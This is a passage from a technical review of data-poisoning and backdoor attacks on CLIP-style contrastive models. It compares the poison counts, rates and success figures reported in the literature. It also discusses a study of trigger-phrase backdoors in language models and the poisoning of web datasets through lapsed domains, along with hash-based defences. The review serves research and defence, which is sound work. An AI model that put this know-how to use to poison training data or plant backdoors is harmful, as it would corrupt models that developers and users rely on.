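| Text encoder only | 25.1% | 88.3% | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0% | 1.9% | 83.6 |

Either encoder could learn most of the false link alone, which supports the claim that a model can fit false pairs by changing either one. The image encoder was generally better at ranking aeroplanes near the top, while the text encoder more often ranked one first. Yang, He and colleagues found the same pattern in a single run on COCO, where the best-placed target ranked 17.6 on average when only the image encoder was trained and 23.2 when only the text encoder was trained.

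They don't explain why the two differ, and some of the differences are small. The figures of 95.8% and 95.5% are practically identical, and the gap between 20.8% and 13.0% was not statistically significant.

Freezing one encoder also shows only what the other can do alone. It doesn't show how two encoders share the change when both are free to move, which is what matters for Carlini and Terzis. The experiment's poisoned set had varied images as well as varied captions, so it gave no special advantage to moving the image embeddings. And a search result improves equally whether the aeroplane's embedding moves towards the sentence's or the sentence's moves towards the aeroplane's. A linear probe would have distinguished the two, because its labels could not have changed with the image encoder frozen.

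Yang, He and colleagues measured how much each encoder changes when poisoning can alter both. They compared the embeddings of test images and test sentences in a clean model and a poisoned one, and their results conflict. In the main text, they report that the image embeddings changed more. A version with one caption per image gave the same result, with average cosine distances of 0.047 for images and 0.044 for text. But when they repeated the original measurement five times, the text embeddings changed more (0.103 against 0.094), and the difference was statistically significant. These are averages over general test data, so they may be a poor guide to how the embeddings of the poisoned pairs changed.

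They also tried every combination of 20 classes and found it hardest to link sentences to photographs of people. This fits the idea that clean pairs hold embeddings in place, because people also appear in many photographs labeled as other classes, and those photographs have true captions.

### Memorisation as an explanation

The gradient shows the direction of a false caption's effect, but it doesn't explain why so few false captions are enough. Carlini and Terzis attribute this to overfitting. Models generally do better on their training examples than on new ones, and this gap is larger for contrastive models than for ordinary classifiers. The attacker benefits from the gap because the target image is a training example. Carlini and Terzis take both facts about overfitting from earlier work and did not measure memorisation in their own poisoned models.

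Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, developed a way to measure it, which they call CLIPMem. They train one model, f, on data that include a given pair and another model, g, on data that do not. For each model they calculate an alignment score A, which is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus the image's average similarity to unrelated captions and the caption's average similarity to unrelated images. The memorisation score of a pair with image I and caption T is the difference:

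$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T).$$

The rescaled scores lie between −1 and 1. Comparing two models is necessary because an accurate caption for an easy photograph fits well even in a model that never trained on the pair. A high score means the pair fits only because the model trained on it, which is what an attacker needs from a false caption.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues then trained CLIP models on about 70,000 pairs from COCO for 100 passes, with some captions deliberately made false. They shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 pairs whose memorisation they were measuring. The shuffled pairs had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correct ones. In a model trained without shuffling, correct pairs averaged 0.438, so the false captions hardly affected how the model memorised the rest. This is consistent with a targeted attack that leaves ordinary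 behaviour intact.

Repetition may not be essential for memorisation. In another run, the model trained on seven million pairs for a single pass, so it saw each pair once. The ten most memorised pairs still had vague or incorrect captions, such as a note that the photographer had not had time to describe the pictures. But people had written those captions on a photo-sharing site, and the run included no deliberately false ones.

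Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that memorisation happens more in the text encoder than in the image encoder, which is less helpful to Carlini and Terzis. They base this partly on scores of 0.209 for text and 0.168 for images. These figures are a little unreliable, because the next section of their paper gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score, and because the two scores come from different kinds of variation, with crops for the images and alternative captions for the text.

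Even if the conclusion is right, it doesn't refute the argument about varied captions. Each shuffled image had only one false caption, and the shuffling had separated that caption from its genuine image, so the captions lacked both things that are supposed to keep them in place in a targeted attack. In their closest test of variety, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues gave each image five true captions instead of one, which lowered the average score from 0.438 to 0.423. This might mean that many sentences are harder for a model to fit individually, but the effect is small and the captions were not false.

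Wang, Boenisch and colleagues (2026), in *MultiMem*, extended the measurement to models that also learn from sound and video. Memorisation was highest in examples whose parts had little to do with one another. For the most memorised 1%, the model placed the embeddings of these unrelated parts extremely close together. Their explanation is that the model can't fit such examples using general patterns, so it memorises them one at a time. A successful targeted attack would likewise leave the embeddings of the dog photograph and its basketball captions extremely close together, despite the mismatch. However, the mismatches in *MultiMem* were accidental ones in small datasets and weren't chosen to change a label.

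This study also points to text as the main source of memorisation. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues trained a model on sound, images and text and added random noise to one type of embedding at a time. Noise in the text embeddings lowered the memorisation score for image-text pairs from 0.222 to 0.181, while noise in the image embeddings lowered it only to 0.201. Text may drive memorisation in general even if a varied caption set still forces the change onto the image, but no experiment has yet measured both in the same poisoned model.

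### A slow start

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that, early in training, the similarity between image and caption rises quickly in clean pairs and more slowly in poisoned ones. Their defence, RoCLIP, is based on this difference.

Their explanation is that thousands of dog photographs with captions about dogs all require similar changes to the encoders' parameters, so their gradients reinforce one another and the encoders learn these pairs quickly. A dog photograph with a basketball caption requires a change that almost no other pair supports. This is compatible with the formula for a single image. The pull on a poisoned pair is strong whenever the pair comes up in training, but it comes up rarely, and the steps in between do not reinforce it.

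Their evidence for this is limited. They added 15 pairs matching a photograph of a deer with captions about trucks, and during training they checked which caption in a large random pool was closest to each image. Most clean images were closest to a caption of the right category, while the deer was not closest to a caption about trucks. But they recorded this while training with RoCLIP, a defence that regularly replaces an image's own caption with the closest one in the pool. RoCLIP was therefore already interfering with the false pairs, so the result doesn't show how quickly the deer image and the truck captions would have become close in ordinary training.

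In ordinary training the delay seems to be short. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) reports that poisoned pairs become inseparable from clean ones after one pass of pre-training. Yang, He and colleagues found that their attack worked well after one or two passes of fine-tuning, although their model had already learned to match images with text. The effect may keep growing after accuracy levels off. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman stopped training after 24 passes because further training brought little improvement and made the model more prone to poisoning.

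## The experiment with three examples in three million

Carlini and Terzis trained an open-source version of CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions. Its image encoder was a ResNet-50, a widely used vision network, and its text encoder was a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They used batches of 1,024 pairs, far smaller than OpenAI's. The implementation reached higher accuracy on this dataset than OpenAI had reported for CLIP, so poor training is unlikely to explain the results.

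### Random images and labels

For each attempt, Carlini and Terzis chose a target image and an ImageNet class at random, then made between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs linking the image to captions about that class.

Drawing the target class at random makes it easy to rule out luck. Whatever label an unpoisoned model gives an image, a class drawn from 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of matching it. In 32 attempts, the chance of even one accidental success is about 3%.

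Carlini and Terzis plotted a curve of the success rate against the number of poisoned pairs, and nothing suggests that three is a threshold. Three is the only number for which their text states a success rate on this dataset, about 40%.

The abstract of "Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" changed between the first preprint and the version presented at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations. The published abstract gives three images for targeted poisoning and 300 for a backdoor. Summaries that rely on the preprint may give other numbers.

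### How precise the 40% is

Thirteen successes across the 32 trained models would be 40.6%, which fits "40%" best if there was one three-pair attempt per model. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ observed in n attempts:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

With $\hat p=13/32$, the interval runs from about 26% to 58%. A true rate of 50% would be consistent with this result, while 25% would be a little surprising.

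With three poisoned examples, the attack on CLIP worked in under half the attempts, perhaps 13 of 32. People often call three examples "sufficient" to poison CLIP, and the published abstract describes targeted poisoning as "requiring" control of 0.0001% of the data, but neither word means here that the attack usually works. The success rate is still bad for anyone who relies on the model. If an attacker would accept any one of three target images, and each had an independent 40% chance, at least one would receive its chosen label 78% of the time.

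The number of attempts is a little uncertain. Carlini and Terzis planted several targeted attacks in each model and needed only 32 models, so the different poison counts seem to have shared models. Training 32 new models for each of ten poison counts would have taken around 30,000 GPU-hours. With shared models, a model with three false pairs for one image probably also had false pairs for other images. A model with one set of three and another of 512 would have 515 false pairs, or 0.017% of the data.

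These extra pairs probably didn't help much, because they linked different images to different classes. In memorisation experiments by Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, hundreds of false captions hardly affected how the model memorised other pairs. Still, the figure of 0.0001% is for the pairs aimed at one image, and the training set may have contained more poison than that.

A single average also can't show whether every image had a 40% chance or whether some images were easy to poison and others nearly impossible. Semi-supervised models, which learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, provide some evidence for the second possibility. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained 1,600 such models to test every combination of 40 target images and 40 source images, which the attack used as examples of the chosen class. The attack succeeded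 in 51% of cases overall, but the rate was 25% when the chosen label was "horse" and 85% for some other labels, such as "bird". Some target images hardly ever received the chosen label, and Carlini could not find out why. If CLIP behaves the same way, the chance of a successful attack on a particular image could be far from 40%.

### Ninety poisoned views

The model passes through the data 30 times, so it processes 90 million pairs, counting repeats, and 90 of them are poisoned. Longer training doesn't change this share of one in a million, but over the 30 passes each poisoned pair can change the encoders 30 times.

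Three captions also offer little variety. The argument that moving one image is simpler than moving every caption is easy to believe with 80 captions but much weaker with three. The attack still works with three, which suggests that a little variety is enough, or that genuine images keep the captions from moving.

Carlini and Terzis trained each linear probe on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet photographs, about 50 per class. Since the probes failed exactly when the zero-shot classifier did, the poisoned image must have moved close to real photographs of the chosen class, as well as to sentences about it. Carlini and Terzis mention this match only in passing, while discussing backdoors, and give no counts, though an exact match across all the models would be a strong result.

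They also don't specify which caption set produced the 40% success rate. They write that for the backdoor experiments they "no longer" used captions that assume knowledge of the zero-shot sentences, which implies that at least some of the targeted attempts used such captions. Many users probably copy CLIP's published sentences, but the attack might succeed less often against a user who writes new ones.

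The three false pairs did not measurably lower ordinary accuracy, which is hardly surprising because they were only one in a million of the training pairs. Accuracy also held up in models with hundreds of false pairs, which is more informative.

### Where the figure of 1% comes from

Carlini and Terzis contrast their poisoning rate of 0.0001% with a rate of about 1% in earlier attacks on supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. Their rate is 10,000 times lower, which seems inconsistent with their view that contrastive models are harder to poison than ordinary classifiers.

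The two papers they cite for the 1% don't support it very well. Saha and colleagues studied backdoors in image-only models trained without labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used much less than 1%.

Shafahi and colleagues studied clean-label attacks, so they could not give any image a false label. Instead, they took an ordinary picture from the chosen class, which they call the base image, and altered it slightly so that the network would represent it much like the target image. If f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x, x′ is the target and b is the base, the poisoned image p is

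$$p=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x-b\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the poisoned image resemble the target inside the network. The second makes it resemble the base image to a person, and β sets the balance between them. A reviewer sees a dog and labels the image "dog". The classifier then has to place a point very close to the target on the "dog" side of its boundary, so the target may end up on that side too.

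They first tested this on transfer learning, in which a user freezes a trained network and trains only a final layer on top, much like a linear probe. The network had to tell dogs from fish after training on 900 images of each. A single poisoned image was enough for the attack to succeed on all 1,099 targets they tried, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This attack used fewer poisoned examples than the one on CLIP, and its poison rate was as high as about 0.06% only because the training set was so small.

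That perfect score depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew the frozen network and its parameters, whereas poisoning CLIP with false captions requires no knowledge of the model. The final layer also had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every example, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

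The attack was harder when the user retrained every layer. With one poisoned image, retraining changed the early layers until the network separated that image from the target again. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this by using many different base images and adding a faint copy of the target to each. With 50 poisoned images, about 60% of 30 attempts succeeded on CIFAR-10. That dataset has 50,000 training images, so the poison rate was 0.1%, a tenth of the figure that Carlini and Terzis cite. In a related test, the attack succeeded on 70% of the target images that the network had classified with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

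The 1% seems to be a customary limit more than a measured requirement. Carlini writes that researchers had consistently used it for over ten years. Some attacks did use the full 1%, but allowing an attacker that much data doesn't show that the attacker needs it. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues successfully attacked a classifier trained on all of ImageNet by changing 0.1% of its training images, again without false labels. The gap between supervised clean-label attacks and the attack on CLIP is therefore closer to a factor of 1,000 than 10,000.

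### The cost of keeping labels correct

Much of the remaining gap comes from the clean-label rule, which the attack on CLIP does not follow.

The method of Geiping and colleagues shows what this rule costs. They point out that an attacker without restrictions could simply insert the target image with the wrong label. Since their rules forbid this, they look for small changes Δ to correctly labelled images that imitate its effect on training:

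$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x',y')\approx\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i).$$

The left side is the gradient that the target image x′ would produce if it had the chosen label y′. The right side is the average gradient of P altered images that keep their correct labels $y_i$. The model's parameters are θ. In practice the attack matches only the direction of the two gradients, because their sizes vary too much during training. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 0.1% is nearly 1,300 altered images, used in place of one mislabelled image.

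Shafahi and colleagues call the mislabelled version a "straightforward one-shot attack" and expect overfitting to make it work. Carlini likewise writes that a model able to memorise its training data will learn a false label from one example. One image in ImageNet would be a poison rate of 0.00008%, slightly below the rate of the three-pair attack on CLIP. If Shafahi and Carlini are right, supervised models have no advantage once false labels are allowed. But they treat the point as obvious and give no success rate, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

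In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) ran a roughly similar experiment on a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images. Their attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the training data, but could add images with false identities. Five poisoned samples were enough to make the system assign a chosen identity to one particular input and close variants of it. They generally aimed for a high success rate, giving "over 90%" as an example.

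They call this a backdoor, but the version with five samples has no trigger pattern and is close to targeted poisoning. Their attacks with a trigger pattern needed about 50 samples. Five samples in 600,000 is a rate of 0.0008%. The attack on CLIP used three examples, at about an eighth of that rate. The attack on faces also had to work on slightly different images, while the attack on CLIP only had to make the model mislabel an image from its own training data. On this evidence, contrastive models aren't dramatically easier to poison than supervised ones when the attacker can use false labels in both cases.

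Comparing the attacks under different rules is still useful for judging how exposed these systems are in practice. Researchers imposed the clean-label rule because people often check the labels in supervised datasets and might remove an obvious mislabelling. Web-scraped captions get no such review, so someone attacking CLIP can use false captions that pass automatic filters, while someone attacking a carefully checked dataset often can't use false labels. The comparison is much weaker evidence about whether contrastive learning is unusually good at absorbing false examples.

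### The comparison with semi-supervised learning

Semi-supervised learning is a better comparison in one respect, because its unlabelled images also come from unchecked sources. Carlini and Terzis give a poison rate of 0.1% for attacks on it, 1,000 times the rate in their own attack.

A semi-supervised model guesses labels for its unlabelled images and then trains on those guesses. The attacker can add images but has no caption or label in which to put a false claim. Carlini got round this by adding a series of blended images that leads from a labelled picture s of the chosen class to the target x′:

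$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,s+\alpha\,x',\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The model learns the correct label for s, then gives the same label to the first blend because the two images look almost identical, then to the next blend, and so on until it gives the label to the target. In one training run, the model learned the first image after about ten passes and gave the target the chosen label at pass 80. A false caption makes this chain unnecessary because it states the chosen class directly.

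At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Carlini's attempts succeeded 67% of the time on average across several training methods and three datasets. The rate for CLIP was 40%, so the factor of 1,000 compares attacks with different success rates. The semi-supervised attacker also needed to know one of the labelled training images. Without that knowledge, only about half the attempts succeeded, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

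| Attack | False labels or captions? | Poisoned examples | Poison rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, CLIP | Yes | 3 of 3 million | 0.0001% | About 40% |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues, face recognition | Yes | 5 of about 600,000 | 0.0008% | Aim of over 90% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, final layer only | No | 1 of 1,801 | 0.06% | 100% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, all layers | No | 50 of about 50,000 | 0.1% | About 60% |
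| Carlini, semi-supervised on CIFAR-10 | No | 50 of 50,000 | 0.1% | 71% |

The factor of 1,000 compares poisoning rates, and the difference in the number of examples is much smaller. A rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 is 50 images, about 17 times as many as the three pairs in the CLIP attack. The remaining factor of 60 comes from dataset size, because Conceptual Captions is 60 times as large as CIFAR-10. This factor is meaningful only if an attacker needs proportionally more poison on a larger dataset.

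Carlini's experiments can't settle whether this is so, because he increased the number of poisoned images in proportion to the dataset. He also poisoned 0.1% of a dataset of 604,388 house-number images, or about 600 images, and 16 of 24 attempts succeeded, compared with 17 of 24 on CIFAR-10. The results don't show whether 50 images would have been enough there too. Carlini and Terzis tried their own attack on a dataset of 15 million pairs, and it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisoned pairs.

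## Whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters

Those 15 million pairs came from YFCC, a collection of photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr. They provide a first test of whether an attacker who needs three poisoned pairs in three million would need the same number or the same fraction in a larger dataset. For the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP, the same number would be three pairs, while the same fraction, 0.0001%, would be 400.

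The gap widens as datasets grow. LAION, an organisation that publishes open image-text datasets, counts about 5.5 billion pairs in its Re-LAION-5B collection. An attacker would need to poison about 5,500 of them if the required fraction stayed the same, but only three, or one in every 1.8 billion, if the required number did.

If an attack needs a fixed fraction of the dataset, growth makes little difference to an attacker who controls a constant share of the web, since a wider crawl also collects more of that attacker's pages. An attacker with only a handful of pages has a harder time supplying the growing number of examples required. If an attack needs a fixed number, a larger dataset helps the attacker, who needs no more examples than before and has more chances of getting them collected. The requirement could also fall between the two. If it grew with the square root of the dataset's size,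 three pairs in three million would correspond to about 35 in 400 million.

### How clean data could oppose the poison

A larger dataset contains more correctly captioned photographs of dogs and more genuine captions about basketball, and both counteract the false captions on the dog photograph. But the model still trains on each poisoned pair once per pass through the dataset.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a theoretical argument for the fraction. Let N be the size of the training set and n the number of clean examples that the most data-efficient learner needs to label a particular test input correctly. The conjecture is that any defence can tolerate at most

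$$\Theta(N/n)$$

poisoned examples, where Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". For a given input, doubling the dataset doubles the tolerable amount of poison.

A voting scheme shows where N/n comes from. Suppose a learner needs n = 1,000 examples to recognise the dog in the target image. A defender with N = 3 million training examples could divide them into 3,000 groups, train a model on each group and let the models vote. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one group, so the attacker would need roughly 1,500 poisoned examples to swing the vote. With 400 million training examples, the attacker would need roughly 200,000 poisoned ones.

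CLIP has no such protection, because it is a single model trained on all the data at once. The conjecture limits what the best possible defence could withstand, so an undefended model could still fail with three poisoned pairs at any dataset size. The conjecture is also unproven in general. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), rigorous proofs exist for two cases, including the memorisation of individual instances.

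### Fifteen pairs in fifteen million

On YFCC, the attack used 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million and succeeded 20% of the time, which fits neither simple rule well. This is the same fraction as three in three million, so the success rate should have stayed at about 40% if only the fraction mattered. If only the number mattered, 15 pairs should have done at least as well as three. Carlini and Terzis still say that poisoning a model trained on YFCC "isn't much harder".

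Chance could explain the shortfall. Twenty per cent of 32 models is 6.4, so the attack presumably succeeded in six or seven, compared with about 13 on Conceptual Captions. If the true success rates were equal, Fisher's exact test puts the probability of a gap at least this large at about 10% for six successes and 18% for seven, both above the customary 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for six out of 32 is 9% to 35%, which overlaps the 26% to 58% interval for the three-pair attack.

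With 32 trials per dataset, a standard test would detect a difference between true rates of 20% and 40% only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take around 82 models per dataset. Carlini and Terzis report that training one YFCC model takes roughly 600 GPU-hours, so the YFCC half alone would take about 49,000 GPU-hours.

The uncertainty makes a fixed fraction harder to rule out than a fixed number. A proper test of the fixed number would compare 15 pairs on YFCC with 15 pairs on Conceptual Captions, but the text gives no success rate for the latter. It was presumably higher than the 40% for three pairs. If it was 70%, for example, 32 trials would be more than enough to show that the same number of pairs did worse on the larger dataset.

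Even then, size might not be the reason. The two datasets also differ in their photographs and caption styles, and Carlini and Terzis did not test the targeted attack on smaller and larger samples of the same dataset.

### Backdoors at different dataset sizes

They did run that kind of test for backdoors. Training on larger datasets would have cost too much, so they shrank Conceptual Captions and kept the number of poisoned pairs constant. They again used the backdoor z-score, with eight models for each setting.

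With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong at every dataset size from 50,000 to three million pairs, even though the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. Carlini and Terzis suggest that there is a threshold, and that a dataset can grow without weakening the attack as long as the attacker has inserted "enough" examples.

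Either a fixed number or a fixed fraction could produce this pattern. If a backdoor needs some minimum poison rate and gains little above it, that minimum would be between about 0.004% and 0.0075%, because the 75 pairs began to fail between one and two million training examples. At the same minimum, 300 pairs would begin to fail between four and eight million. The experiment stopped at three million, so it could not have shown that failure.

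*CleanCLIP* (2023) reports a similar test with the same weakness. With 1,500 poisoned pairs carrying a patch trigger, the attack succeeded 99.73%, 98.85% and 99.94% of the time on datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and three million pairs. These rates are so close to 100% that any effect of dataset size would be hard to see. The poison rate seemed to matter more when removing the backdoor. After the paper's repair procedure, the attack still succeeded 24.66% of the time on the model with the smallest training set, which the paper attributes to that model's higher poison rate.

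Both experiments measured backdoors, so the results may not carry over to targeted poisoning. Clean images don't contain the checkerboard patch, so adding more of them does little to weaken the association the encoder has learned between the patch and the attacker's label. In targeted poisoning, the target image is an ordinary photograph, and every similar photograph with a true caption weakens its association with the false label.

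Larger datasets usually come with larger models, which may partly offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis found that a model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor. One with five million sometimes did, with z-scores from 0.3 to 5.4, and one with 30 million always did, with z-scores from 5.1 to 5.9.

### Evidence from language models

The largest study of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), concerns language models. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text generally grew in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

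The poisoned documents began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size, but with 250, every size showed an increase of over 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the rate fell by a factor of more than 20 while the required number stayed between 100 and 250. Since 100 documents were too few at every size, 250 was not far more than the attack needed.

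Model size and data size grew together in the main comparison, so larger models could have offset the extra clean text by learning faster from each poisoned document. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the backdoor again appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents. They also fine-tuned a model with eight billion parameters, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate.

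Continuing to train a poisoned model on clean text alone slowly weakened the backdoor. Packing many poisoned examples into each batch also made the attack less efficient. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

This result is only suggestive for targeted attacks on contrastive models. The study tested backdoors, whose trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so the additional clean text did not contradict the poisoned examples. A language model also has no second encoder that could absorb the false association, and its loss does not compare each example with the others in its batch. The behaviour tested was about as simple as possible. Anthropic writes in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

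The answer in language models also depends on the attacker's aim. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much random poisoning worsens a language model's predictions on clean text in general. With ε as the poison rate, it defines the damage as

$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

where the two P's are the perplexities of the poisoned model and of a matching clean one, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Here the fraction matters, though the fitted constants change with model size and during training. A plausible reason is that this kind of poison has to compete with clean data over the same ordinary text. Targeted poisoning falls somewhere in between, with a single unusual image but many clean images like it.

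### A targeted test on 400 million pairs

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports a targeted experiment on LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million image-caption pairs, far larger than YFCC. The researchers chose ten target images, assigned each a different ImageNet class, and paired each image with 1,000 existing captions that contained the name of its assigned class. The CLIP model they trained on this dataset gave six of the ten images the assigned label.

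| Dataset | Poisoned pairs per target image | Fraction of dataset | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 3 | 0.0001% | About 40% | 32 models |
| YFCC subset, 15 million | 15 | 0.0001% | About 20% | 32 models |
| LAION-400M, 408 million | 1,000 | 0.00025% | 60% | 10 images in one model |

(An appendix to the LAION experiment gives the fraction as 0.000025%, but the main text's 0.00025% is the correct result of the division.)

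This attack used 333 times as many poisoned pairs per image as the attack on Conceptual Captions, and 2.5 times the fraction of the training data, but its success rate was only moderately higher. That is roughly what one would expect if the fraction mattered, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that three pairs are enough for a dataset of any size.

It doesn't rule that idea out, however. With ten images, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 31% to 83%. Carlini and colleagues used a different image encoder and larger batches, and all ten outcomes came from a single training run. The four failures might have involved images or classes that resist poisoning whatever the number of pairs. Most importantly, the experiment used only one poison count, so 1,000 pairs often works on a dataset of this size, but the minimum could be much lower.

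A second set of attacks on the same model used 1,000 pairs for each of ten harmless images. The aim was to make a safety filter that relies on CLIP embeddings classify those images as unsafe, and it worked for nine. This may have been easier because an image only has to come close enough to one of several forbidden concepts, whereas the first attack had to make one class score higher than 999 others.

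For targeted poisoning, the results so far fit a fixed fraction of poisoned examples better than a fixed number, but the three experiments differ in too many ways to give a formula. An experiment that varied both the number of poisoned pairs and the size of a single dataset would be more informative, but nobody seems to have published one for targeted attacks on CLIP.

### Whether outsiders can reach the data

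Anthropic argues that getting any poisoned examples into a training set was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number they needed. Some studies assume this difficulty. The attacker in *ToxicTextCLIP*, for example, can publish between one and 10,000 poisoned examples but can't be sure that the final dataset will include them.

Carlini and colleagues investigated how much opportunity attackers have in practice to poison training data. For copyright, privacy and cost reasons, the maintainers of most large image-text datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. By then, some of the addresses may belong to someone else, who can serve different images from the ones the maintainers saw.

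Images on sites whose domain registration had lapsed made up 0.71% of LAION-400M, 1.04% of Conceptual Captions and 1.51% of COYO-700M, another large image-text collection. Not all of those sites were for sale, but an attacker could have bought control of an estimated 0.01% of LAION-400M for $60 in 2023, and at least 0.05% for $1,000.

That 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and it is 100 times the fraction poisoned in the three-pair attack. An attacker can poison more images in a larger dataset, so size alone doesn't protect a dataset even if targeted poisoning needs a fixed fraction of the examples.

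The number of pairs an attack needs still limits the choice of label. An attacker who controls only images has to work with the captions already on the list, and Carlini and colleagues chose classes whose names appeared in at least 1,000 suitable captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* found that in a collection of about a million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 captions usable for an attack. If a few pairs are enough, an attacker could probably target almost any label, but if an attack takes hundreds, only common labels are possible.

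This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the change. Carlini and colleagues monitored requests to some of the lapsed sites and recorded at least 29 downloads of Conceptual Captions and ten of LAION-400M per month. They served no poisoned images. They looked for signs of earlier attacks on these two datasets and found no malicious case.

The paper describes a second weakness in text datasets that use periodic snapshots of Wikipedia. A bad edit can enter the dataset if the snapshot is taken before a volunteer reverts it. The paper estimates that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on editing would lower that figure in practice. This is mainly a concern for language models, but it shows that regular human moderation doesn't automatically protect a training set.

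They propose separate countermeasures for these two weaknesses. For snapshots, they suggest randomising the order in which articles are copied, or holding each snapshot back so that trusted moderators can correct it. For lists of web addresses, they recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software then discards any image that doesn't match its hash.

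Hashes are effective against replaced images, but they also reject many harmless ones, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep more of the data, but Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a poisoned image that matches it.

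The maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. Carlini's team also added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes, and LAION made the check optional for LAION-400M because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. LAION later released Re-LAION-5B, which removed links to potentially illegal material, a different problem from false captions.

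A hash also can't show that a caption was ever true. If an attacker publishes a false image-caption pair before the maintainers build their list, the image will match its hash, and only checking the pair itself could catch the false caption.

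## Poisoning models trained on images alone

Image-only models such as SimCLR and MoCo train without captions or class labels, so an attacker can't poison them with a false caption. Adding copies of the dog photograph would only teach the encoder that crops of that photograph resemble one another, which is what it learns about every picture. The label "basketball" appears only when a user trains a classifier on labelled images, which the attacker can't access.

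The attacker can still influence which pictures have similar embeddings. If the dog photograph's embedding lies among those of basketball pictures, a linear probe that recognises basketballs will probably label the dog "basketball". The attacker therefore needs some pictures of the chosen class, known as reference images, and a way to make the encoder give the target image a similar embedding to theirs. Liu and colleagues present PoisonedEncoder as the first attack to do this.

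### The optimisation problem and a shortcut

They begin by writing down what an ideal attack would achieve. For one target image x′ and a set R of reference images, the attacker wants the poisoned set $X_p$ that solves

$$\max_{X_p}\;\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x'),f_{\theta^*}(r)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*=\underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(X_c\cup X_p;\theta).$$

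Here $X_c$ is the clean training data, $f_\theta$ is the encoder with parameters θ, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the contrastive loss. The expression on the left is the attacker's aim, to make the target image as similar as possible, on average, to the reference images. The condition on the right is ordinary training, in which the encoder's parameters minimise the loss on the clean and poisoned images together.

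The problem is hard because one optimisation is nested inside the other. Testing a single candidate for $X_p$ requires training an encoder, and improving the candidate step by step requires calculating how a small change to a poisoned image would alter the encoder's final parameters. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the clean data nor the loss, so the attacker cannot do this calculation.

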